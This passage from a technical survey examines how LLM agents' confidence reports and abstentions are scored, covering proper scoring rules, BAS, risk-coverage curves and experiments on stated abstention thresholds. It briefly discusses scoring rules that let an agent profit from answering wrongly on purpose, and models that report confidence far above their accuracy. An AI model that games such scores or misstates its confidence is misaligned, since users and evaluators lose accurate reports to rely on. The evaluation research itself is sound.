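The same effect complicates the larger experiment on WebShop, a simulated online store. Of 500 runs, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 that ended because the agent produced output the software couldn't read. Of the remaining 308, 163 finished and 145 (47%) reached the 30-step limit. The unfinished runs were about three times as long as the finished ones, yet the agent's average confidence in the two groups differed by less than one percentage point. Scoring only the finished runs would have left out the other 145, which were probably harder.

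Including the unfinished runs as failures lowered the log loss from 0.82 to 0.66 because the agent's recalibrated confidence reports were fairly low, which made them look accurate on runs labeled as failures. Nobody knows how those runs would have ended, so the lower loss doesn't show that the agent forecast them well. When Raghu and colleagues instead used the model's average token probability as the confidence, which was higher, the same change raised the log loss by 2.07. The WebShop results therefore show that the treatment of unfinished runs can change how accurate confidence reports appear, but they don't show which assessment is right.

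All of these experiments used one model in one agent set-up, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The proofs don't depend on the model or the set-up, but the choice of score could matter more or less for other agents.

### Why step probabilities don't multiply

Some agents instead report, at each step, the chance that the *current step* is correct. Multiplying these reports can give the wrong forecast for the whole run, because the steps may not fail independently. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and each succeeds 90% of the time. The agent completes 90% of its runs if the two steps always fail together, and 80% if they never fail in the same run. Reports of 90% are calibrated for each step in both cases, but their product, 81%, is right only if the steps are independent. With ten such steps, the chance of completing a run could be anywhere from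 0 to 90%, while the product is 35%.

Lin and colleagues give the exact relation for two steps with success rates a and b and correlation ρ:

chance that both succeed = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The probability that every step succeeds is the chance that the first succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds *given that the first did*, and so on. These conditional probabilities can't be calculated from each step's separate success rate alone.

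Lin and colleagues compared the product of per-step success rates with the actual chance of making no wrong steps in ALFWorld, the text-based household game that Hathidara also used. They counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the remaining route to the goal, as computed by a planning program. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product over the first 20 steps was 0.49, but the actual chance was 0.62. The product was too low because mistakes clustered in the same runs.

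With an agent's own reports, the product can easily be too high instead, because multiplying also compounds overconfidence. Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. The expected calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers, and between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product over the chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence on single questions had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

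A run can also succeed after a wrong step, which the product doesn't account for. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the agents got back to where they had been in about 60% of cases, but only 10% of those runs succeeded for Qwen3.5-9B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents had used too many of their steps repairing the damage. At the first error, both models' average confidence in the action was about 85%.

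### Stated confidence against a step counter

The direct alternative is to ask for the chance of final success at every step, and Lin and colleagues did this as well. They collected reports from two models on the same 300 HotpotQA questions, with a limit of six steps, and from two small models in ALFWorld, with a limit of 50. The table shows the average report minus the success rate among runs that got that far, so positive numbers mean overconfidence:

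| Model and task | Success rate | Gap at early steps (points) | Gap at late steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were heavily overconfident at late steps, although the figure for Gemini rests on only 13 late reports. This is probably because a run that is still going at a late step is often likely to fail. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that finished in three steps and in 13% of those that reached the limit. The step number is part of the history, so an honest report should fall as the limit approaches, but the models' reports didn't fall nearly enough.

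An evaluator who pools all the steps can miss late overconfidence because early underconfidence offsets it. Recalibrating the pooled reports of Qwen2.5-32B with isotonic regression lowered their expected calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A correction that also used the step number could address it.

An agent's confidence in its current step and its forecast of final success can be wrong in opposite directions. Late in its ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B's step confidence was 31 points too low, while its forecast for the whole run was 42 points too high.

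Lin and colleagues then compared the agents' forecasts with a simple statistical model that predicts success from the step number alone. In ALFWorld the statistical model did much better. Its Brier score was 0.17 for the runs of Qwen3.5-9B, against 0.30 for the agent's reports, and 0.09 for the runs of Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.60. Llama's reports had an AUROC of 0.29, which means that higher confidence was associated with failure.

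The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since Lin and colleagues fitted the step counter to past outcomes but not the agents' reports. But even after recalibration, the agents' reports had worse Brier scores (0.20 and 0.10) than the step counter. The product of Qwen3.5-9B's step confidences was better at ranking than its direct forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.53. That may be largely because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step, so it also tracks the number of steps taken.

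On HotpotQA, by contrast, Gemini's reports ranked runs better than the step counter did, but their Brier score was worse by about 0.05. The step counter ranked runs no better than chance because they were so short and similar in length. For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences there were too small to establish which was better. The evidence from long runs comes only from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so although it shows that confidence reports need to be compared with a step counter, it doesn't show that stronger agents' reports would do worse than a step counter.

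The counter must use only what is known during the run. A version that also used the run's final length had a better Brier score on HotpotQA (0.20 instead of 0.23), but it can't be used to monitor a live agent because the final length isn't known until the run ends.

Hathidara addresses the same problem by restricting which reports are compared. A report from a successful run may exceed one from a failed run because the task is easier, the attempt is going better, or the episode is nearer its end. Comparing only reports made at the same step of different attempts at the same task leaves only how well the attempt is going as an explanation. In ALFWorld, a step counter distinguished successful runs from failed ones at least as well as the trained agents' reports when Hathidara pooled all steps, but no better than chance within the first three steps. The trained agents' reports did better than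 chance in those steps, mainly because the agents had learned which tasks they would fail. Training did not clearly improve their ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In TextWorld, a second text game, training did improve this ability in the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full episode.

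## How should a scoring rule treat "I don't know"?

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess on a question with four options therefore scores 0.25 points more, on average, than abstaining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that four of the most widely used benchmarks for language models give no credit for declining to answer.

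An evaluator could instead score only the questions the agent answers. But the agent could then improve its score by skipping hard questions, and an agent that never answers would have no score. Two agents with the same score could also give very different numbers of right and wrong answers. In the figures Ravikumar collects for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, two older models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, were both right on about 39% of the questions they answered. But GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions and Claude 3 Opus only 60%. Per 100 questions, GPT-4o gave 38 right answers and 61 wrong ones, while Claude 3 Opus gave 24 right and 37 wrong. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

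A fixed loss for abstaining gives every agent a score, but under the Brier rule it lets an agent score well by giving answers it expects to be wrong. Suppose the loss for abstaining is 0.16. An honest agent that answers with confidence p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is above 0.16 when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the agent abstains in that range. It answers when p is above 0.8, as it should, but also when p is below 0.2. An agent that is sure its answer is wrong can give it anyway, report 0, and receive a perfect loss of 0, because the Brier rule rewards it for predicting its own error even though the answer is useless to the user.

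### Setting a price for wrong answers

A better rule starts from the threshold t, the probability of being right above which an answer is worth having. It gives these rewards, where higher is better:

- 1 − t for a right answer,
- −t for a wrong answer,
- 0 for abstaining.

Answering then earns p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t on average, so it beats abstaining exactly when p is above t. If an agent is sure its answer is wrong, it now loses t by answering. The rule goes back to Chow (1970), who worked out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it.

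Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which choice is best. Dividing by 1 − t gives a version with one point for a right answer and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Adding t gives a version with no penalties, in which abstaining earns t points. For t = 0.75:

| Version | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
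| Chow's rule | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| One point and a penalty | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Partial credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives models the last two versions as different wordings of the same instruction. Ravikumar notes that any three rewards reduce to a single threshold in this way, provided that a right answer earns more than abstaining and a wrong answer earns no more than abstaining:

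t = (abstaining − wrong) / (right − wrong).

The benchmarks that give nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining have a threshold of 0, which is why guessing always pays.

The rule makes abstaining the better choice when a model's probability of success is below the threshold t, but, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) observes, it doesn't ensure that the model estimates that probability accurately. The effect of wrong estimates depends on the threshold. Agents B and C from the earlier example both solve 45 of 50 easy tasks and 15 of 50 hard ones. B reports the true rates, 0.9 and 0.3, while C reports 1.0 and 0.6. Each agent attempts a task only if its report is above t. With a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75), both attempt only the easy tasks and score (45 − 3 × 5)/100 = 0.30 points per task. With a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5), B still attempts only the easy tasks and scores 0.40,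 but C attempts everything, succeeds on 60 tasks and fails on 40, and scores 0.20.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows more generally that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. C needs only one adjustment. A user who knew C's record could require a reported confidence above 0.6 instead of 0.5, and C would then score the same 0.40 as B.

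### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

At t = 0.75, B and C tie even though C is overconfident, because both of C's reports fall on the correct side of the threshold. An evaluator who doesn't know the users' thresholds can average over all of them. Suppose the agent gives an answer with a report r, and a user with threshold t accepts the answer if r is at least t. Under Chow's rule, an accepted answer earns y − t, which is 1 − t if the answer is right and −t if it is wrong. A rejected answer earns 0. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

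∫₀ʳ (y − t) dt = ry − r²/2 = ½[y − (r − y)²].

The last step uses y² = y, which holds because y is 0 or 1. The average reward is therefore half the difference between the outcome and the Brier loss. Once the agent has chosen its answer, the report affects only the Brier loss, so the Brier score measures how well the reports support answer-or-abstain decisions across all thresholds.

The average is ½(0.6 − 0.15) = 0.225 for B and ½(0.6 − 0.20) = 0.20 for C. Of the 0.025 difference, 0.0225 comes from thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, where users accept C's answers on hard tasks when they shouldn't. The other 0.0025 comes from thresholds above 0.9, where users accept C's answers on easy tasks even though only 90% of them are right.

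The term for correctness, y, removes the Brier score's incentive to fail on purpose. An honest agent's expected reward is p²/2, which rises with p. The agent that had a 60% chance of fixing a bug earns 0.18 on average if it tries and reports 0.6. If it leaves the file untouched and reports 0, it earns nothing, the same as an agent that never answers.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that this link between scores and decisions holds for all proper scoring rules. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea back to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966. To state it as a loss, let L_t be the amount a user with threshold t loses compared with someone who knows the outcome. It is 1 − t for rejecting a right answer, t for accepting a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Apart from technical conditions, every proper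 rule is then a weighted average of these losses,

loss of report r = ∫₀¹ w(t) L_t dt,

where the weight w(t) is the curvature G″(t) of the rule's expected-score curve: 2 at every threshold for the Brier loss, and 1/(t(1 − t)) for the log loss.

The plain average of these losses is half the Brier score, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) correctly states. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) omits the factor of one half, although the costs it defines require it. This omission doesn't affect the ranking of agents.

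The formula also lets an evaluator estimate a proper score without seeing the agent's exact confidence. Because L_t depends only on whether the report is above t, the evaluator can draw a random threshold for each task and ask only whether the agent's confidence reaches it. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average. It is noisier than a score computed from the full reports, so it needs more tasks.

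An agent with a better average score can still be worse for some users. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend plotting the average loss at every threshold, a graph called a *Murphy curve*, with losses scaled so that the area under the curve is the Brier score. If one agent's curve is never above another's, the first agent does at least as well under every proper rule and for every user. B's curve is never above C's, but C's curve crosses that of agent A, which solves the same tasks and always reports 0.6. Users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 do better with C, because it lets them accept the easy tasks and reject the hard ones. Users with thresholds above 0.9 do better with A, because they reject all its answers, whereas C's reports of 1.0 lead them to accept answers that aren't reliable enough for them. This is why C beats A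 under the Brier rule but loses under the log rule.

When the plausible thresholds lie in a known range, Flores and colleagues average over that range alone. They move each report outside the range to the nearest end, compute the Brier loss, and subtract the loss that perfect reports would get after the same adjustment. In their example, doctors disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a breast cancer risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the four statistical models they compared had the worst Brier score, 0.042 against 0.026 for the others, but the best score for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports below the range score the same, as do all reports above it. If an agent's users all have thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95, for instance, reports of 0.1 and 0.7 get the same score.

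### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average over thresholds in a different way. Their *Behavioral Alignment Score* uses the version of the rule in which a right answer always earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, a report r earns

r if the answer is right, and r + ln(1 − r) if it is wrong.

BAS is the mean of these rewards over all questions, so higher is better. An agent that never answers gets 0, and the upper limit is 1. The expected reward is r + (1 − p)ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is (p − r)/(1 − r), which is positive when r < p and negative when r > p, so honest reporting (r = p) maximizes the expected reward.

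For a user with one known threshold, this version and Chow's are interchangeable. They differ once an evaluator averages over thresholds, because dividing the rewards by 1 − t gives more weight to users with high thresholds. The table compares the weight that each score gives to a threshold with the weight it gives to t = 0.5:

| Score | t = 0.01 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
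| Log | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| BAS | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |

Schervish's result gives BAS, the Brier score and the log score each a decision-theoretic derivation, although Wu and colleagues list BAS as having one and the other two as lacking it. They also allow evaluators to weight the thresholds in BAS, and weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) makes BAS equal to y minus the Brier loss.

The choice between BAS and Chow's version depends on which value is the same for all users. BAS assumes that a right answer is worth the same to everyone, so for a user with a threshold of 0.99, one wrong answer cancels the value of 99 right ones. Chow's version assumes that the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer is the same for everyone. Flores and colleagues discuss the same issue for net benefit, a measure used in medicine that has the same rewards as BAS. They argue that averaging net benefit over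 thresholds lacks a clear interpretation, because it treats the value of a correct treatment as fixed even for patients who weigh its side effects differently. This objection is weaker for an agent whose right answers save each user about the same amount of work.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them now old, on three sets of questions. On MedQA, a medical multiple-choice test, every model scored above zero, from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, every model scored below zero, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini, so on average users who relied on the stated confidence would have done better to ignore the models. More accurate models tended to score higher, with exceptions. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o got 12% of the problems right and scored −5.06, while the smallest Mistral model got only 5% right and scored −1.68.

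Recalibration with isotonic regression raised Llama 3.3's score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to 0.02. Reporting 19% confidence on every answer, which matches the model's accuracy, would also have scored 0.02. Recalibration therefore removed the penalty for overconfidence but didn't show that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Asking the model for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and keeping the most probable, raised the original score to −0.25 without using outcome data.

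#### When one error dominates

As with the log loss, a single wrong answer with a report of 100% would make the average infinitely bad. Wu and colleagues therefore treat reports above 99.99% as 99.99%, so the lowest possible score for one answer is −8.21. One such error still outweighs eight fully confident right answers. An agent that always reports 100% and is right 89% of the time scores about 0, no better than one that never answers. With a cap of 99.9999%, the same agent would score −0.52.

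King and colleagues apply BAS to agents that do coding and office work, where abstaining means that the user declines the finished work. One of their methods asks a model ten times whether the agent succeeded and uses the share of "true" replies as the confidence. On SkillsBench, a set of long tasks, this method had a Brier score of 0.44, close to the 0.41 from asking the same model for a percentage. But its BAS was −13.87, compared with −0.33 for the percentage. Ten "true" replies produce a confidence of exactly 100%, and each failure at that confidence receives the maximum penalty. King and colleagues describe the same 99.99% cap on confidence, but no average could be below −8.21 under that cap, so the −13.87 must come from a higher one. The size of the gap in BAS therefore depends as much on the cap as on the method.

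The paper's own method splits the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims and multiplies the confidence in each. It had the best BAS on all three benchmarks, at 0.37, 0.08 and 0.14. Always reporting each benchmark's success rate as the confidence would have scored about 0.38, 0.09 and 0.15. This comparison favors the constant report, because it uses past outcomes and the paper's method doesn't, but it shows that a positive BAS can come from avoiding overconfidence alone.

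The heavy penalty for confident errors may suit an agent that can edit a live database. For a research assistant whose user checks every answer, a ranking that depends on a few reports of 100% confidence would be misleading. Publishing the score at each of several thresholds lets readers see where the losses come from.

#### Is the log loss symmetric?

Wu and colleagues argue that the log loss, unlike BAS, "penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence symmetrically". This is true in one sense, since a report of 0.99 before a failure has the same log loss as a report of 0.01 before a success, while BAS penalizes the first far more. In one of their examples, two models have the same log loss and Brier score, but the one with a confident error has a BAS of −0.46 and the one with a very underconfident right answer has a BAS of 0.22.

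But overconfidence usually means reporting more than the true probability, and in that sense the log loss isn't symmetric. The table shows the expected cost of reporting five percentage points too high or too low:

| True probability | Report | Cost in log loss | Cost in BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.0013 |

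When the agent is probably right, BAS and log loss both penalize overconfidence about twice as much as underconfidence. When it is probably wrong, log loss penalizes underconfidence more than overconfidence, while BAS barely penalizes either error because few users would accept the answer anyway. In the benchmark, the two scores were highly correlated across models and tasks because the models' errors were mostly overconfidence. An evaluator who already reports log loss would have learned little about those models by adding BAS.

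### Risk–coverage curves

Research on abstention more often uses a *risk–coverage curve*, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and colleagues (2010). The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, then plots the error rate among the answers kept against coverage, the share of questions answered. Agent B's error rate is 10% when it answers only the easy half of its tasks and 40% when it answers all of them.

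The usual summary is the area under the curve, or AURC, where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected error rate at a randomly chosen coverage. AURC is about 0.19 for B and 0.40 for A, whose constant reports can't separate easy tasks from hard ones. A more practical summary is the largest coverage that keeps the error rate below a target. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which tests systems that identify molecules, reports this coverage for a range of targets and checks on separate data that the error rate stays within the target.

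Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the reports, so C has the same curve as B. This is harmless if someone will choose a cut-off from the agent's record, but a user who treats C's 0.6 as a true probability will accept hard tasks that fail 70% of the time. Real models can also differ in ways the curve doesn't show. When Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium on SimpleQA, the two models had nearly the same AURC (0.75 and 0.74) and expected calibration error (68% and 69%), but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. Llama 3.3 gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

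The area also gives errors very uneven weight. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the error rate among accepted answers shouldn't be averaged over thresholds, and the uneven weights are one reason. With 100 answers, an error on the most confident one counts at every point of the curve, including the first, where it is the only answer. That error adds 0.052 to the area, while an error on the 50th answer adds 0.007 and an error on the last adds 0.0001. These weights aren't based on how much an error would harm a user. To measure ranking alone, some researchers subtract the best area that an agent with the same accuracy could achieve, but the 2024 paper cites evidence that the result still depends on accuracy.

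Agents that favor round numbers also cause a problem by producing ties. If 60 answers all have 100% confidence, no threshold can accept only 30 of them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one program put tied answers in an arbitrary order and drew a separate point for each, which added considerable noise to the curve. Another program let the error rate drop to zero below the lowest coverage that a threshold could reach, which favored methods with many answers tied at the highest confidence.

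### One combined score or several

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, tries to capture abstention and confidence in a single number. The method treats "I don't know" as one more option on a multiple-choice question and looks at the probability the model gives to every option. The *Distributional Correctness Score* is

(probability of the right answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

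The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets 0. Suppose two models both give the right answer 40% probability. The first puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know", and scores 0.12. Both models have the same accuracy and the same log loss on the right answer. Burns tested six small models on twelve benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, from a model with 68% accuracy on the same questions.

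Burns states that the score is intentionally not proper, because a factual question has a fixed answer and the aim is trustworthy behavior rather than calibrated probabilities. But a model can still be uncertain about a fixed answer, and this score gives it an incentive to misreport that uncertainty. Suppose a model estimates that its best answer has a 70% chance of being right and that each of three others has a 10% chance. Reporting those probabilities scores 0.04 on average, while putting 100% on the best answer scores 0.40. If the best answer has less than a 50% chance, the model does best to put 100% on "I don't know". The score therefore rewards the right decision at a threshold of 50%, but it also rewards hiding all remaining uncertainty. A user who accepts only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right couldn't tell from such reports which ones qualify.

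Ravikumar proposes publishing separate numbers: a threshold score, the abstention rate, and a proper score for the confidence in the answers given. The threshold score should appear for a range of thresholds, because medicine and creative writing call for different ones. Applied to the published SimpleQA results, the choice of threshold changes the ranking considerably:

| Model | Share of questions answered | Share of answers that were right | Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | Points per 100 questions, penalty 2 |
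|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 47% | −5 | −54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 44% | −7 | −43 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | −14 | −33 |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 39% | −23 | −83 |
| Never answers | 0% | none given | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 2 (t = 0.67), Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first among the eight models in the full comparison, mainly because it rarely answered. A hypothetical system that never answers would outscore all eight at both penalties. That ranking is correct for a user to whom wrong answers matter that much, since no model was right on more than 47% of the questions it answered. But it doesn't show a developer which model knows more. Results at lower thresholds do, because a model outscores the system that never answers whenever its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t. o1-preview does so at any threshold below 0.47, and Claude 3 Sonnet only below 0.23.

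Ravikumar recommends reporting abstention rates by subject and language, and separating refusals on safety grounds from those due to uncertainty. A model may abstain more on medical questions in Swahili because it knows less, or it may do so even when it could answer them just as well. Comparing its accuracy across subjects and languages, on answered questions of similar difficulty, helps distinguish the two cases.

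The proposal's weak point is that its proper score covers only the questions the agent chose to answer. Ravikumar acknowledges that a model that answers only when confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone, so the figures are strictly comparable only between models that answer the same share of questions. A benchmark can avoid this by collecting a best guess and a confidence report on every question, even when the agent would rather abstain. The Brier score then covers the same questions for every agent, and an evaluator can compute the result at any threshold afterwards. Evaluators still need to test the agent's own choice to answer or abstain separately, under a stated threshold, because an agent can report 30% confidence and answer anyway.

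## Do AI models abstain when the stated rule says they should?

On a benchmark that counts only right answers, guessing can raise a model's score, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that this kind of scoring helps explain why models still state false facts with confidence. Suppose two models have learned the same facts, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The one that guesses will have higher accuracy, so developers who select models by accuracy will tend to choose it.

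Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example with two OpenAI models and the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA:

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
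| o4-mini | Told to always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that when a model is trained only to predict text, its error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to abstain on such questions, but accuracy benchmarks then penalize it for abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they review, only WildBench, which uses real user requests, gives any credit for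 "I don't know". Even there, the reply might get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing factual errors gets 5 or 6.

The argument shows what accuracy grading rewards, but not how strongly developers respond to that incentive. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the SimpleQA questions without being told to, which lowered its accuracy, so its developer, Anthropic, evidently wasn't training for accuracy alone.

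### Stating the rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the questions of existing benchmarks. They consider this more promising than creating new hallucination benchmarks, which leaderboards rarely include. For a threshold of 75%, the added text tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and explains that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. The model then doesn't have to infer how the evaluator weighs errors. With a threshold of 0, the model should always answer, so the same benchmark can still measure accuracy.

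The February 2026 experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 questions. (The notes accompanying the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) Each model saw each question alone, and then with the rule at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose.

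The table shows average scores per question, where a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. The scores without the rule are approximate because they are calculated from the models' rounded scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Penalty 1, with rule | Penalty 3, without rule | Penalty 3, with rule | Penalty 9, without rule | Penalty 9, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
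| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.8 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.9 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule helped every model, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored worse than a system that never answers. At the highest penalty, 9, Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.50, which means that at most about 75% of its answers were right, even though its instructions were to answer only if it was at least 90% sure.

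The study also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. Without a stated rule, this lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it improved every model's score at every penalty when the rule was stated. At a penalty of 0, abstaining is pointless, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, which makes that comparison less direct.

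Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so questions without one are closer to ordinary use. The scores also don't show why the models answered too often. The models may have overestimated their chances of being correct, or they may have estimated those chances well but applied the 90% threshold poorly.

### Separating the threshold from the wording

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon lists three requirements for a model to benefit from following a stated threshold. Abstaining must be an available reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it.

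Moon tested these requirements on 12 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They came from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions were short and factual, and the rule used the same wording as in the study of the four frontier models. In half of the conditions, an extra line told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows abstention rates on 500 questions, with two of the larger open models for comparison:

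| Model | Extra line? | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | No | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints | Yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | No | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention in the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold. The checkpoints had little room to abstain more than 93% of the time, but this ceiling can't explain the results for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, whose abstention rates had plenty of room to rise and barely changed.

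Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, the model abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. With a line that gave no threshold and only allowed it to say "I don't know", it abstained 55% of the time.

Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question across thresholds. A model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being correct might answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9, but should never do the reverse. Without the extra line, the share of questions with at least one such reversal ranged from 1% to 40% across checkpoints and averaged 13.5%. Some reversals could come from random variation or from the stated threshold changing the model's estimate.

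Reversals were rare with the extra line, which allows a more charitable reading. A model that puts its chances below 50% on nearly every question would be right to abstain at all three thresholds. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions at t = 0.5, and when it had to guess on those, it was right only 32% of the time. If it did put its chances that low, its stated confidence didn't reflect that, because when asked how confident it was in its guesses, it gave at least 90% for 93% of them.

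### Supplying the probability

A model that can't estimate its chance of being correct might still apply a threshold correctly if told the probability. To test this, Moon showed each model its earlier answers to 50 questions. For each answer, Moon stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule, and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at a threshold of t = 0.5 and abstains at t = 0.9.

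Moon's measure of this switching is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model that switches gradually around the right point also scores well below 1, so Moon estimated the switching points too. For the final version of OLMo 3, the switching point moved from 55% to 68% as the stated threshold rose from 50% to 90%.

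The response may be weak partly because some models didn't rely only on the number supplied in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 weighted that number about equally with P(True), their own probability that the answer was correct. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied number, so its results are better evidence of a failure to apply the threshold. When Moon removed the question and answer, leaving only an abstract choice, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached between 0.30 and 0.51.

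Models that did well on this test didn't always make good decisions elsewhere. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. But when they had to judge their own chances of being right, their abstention rates rose by only about three percentage points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

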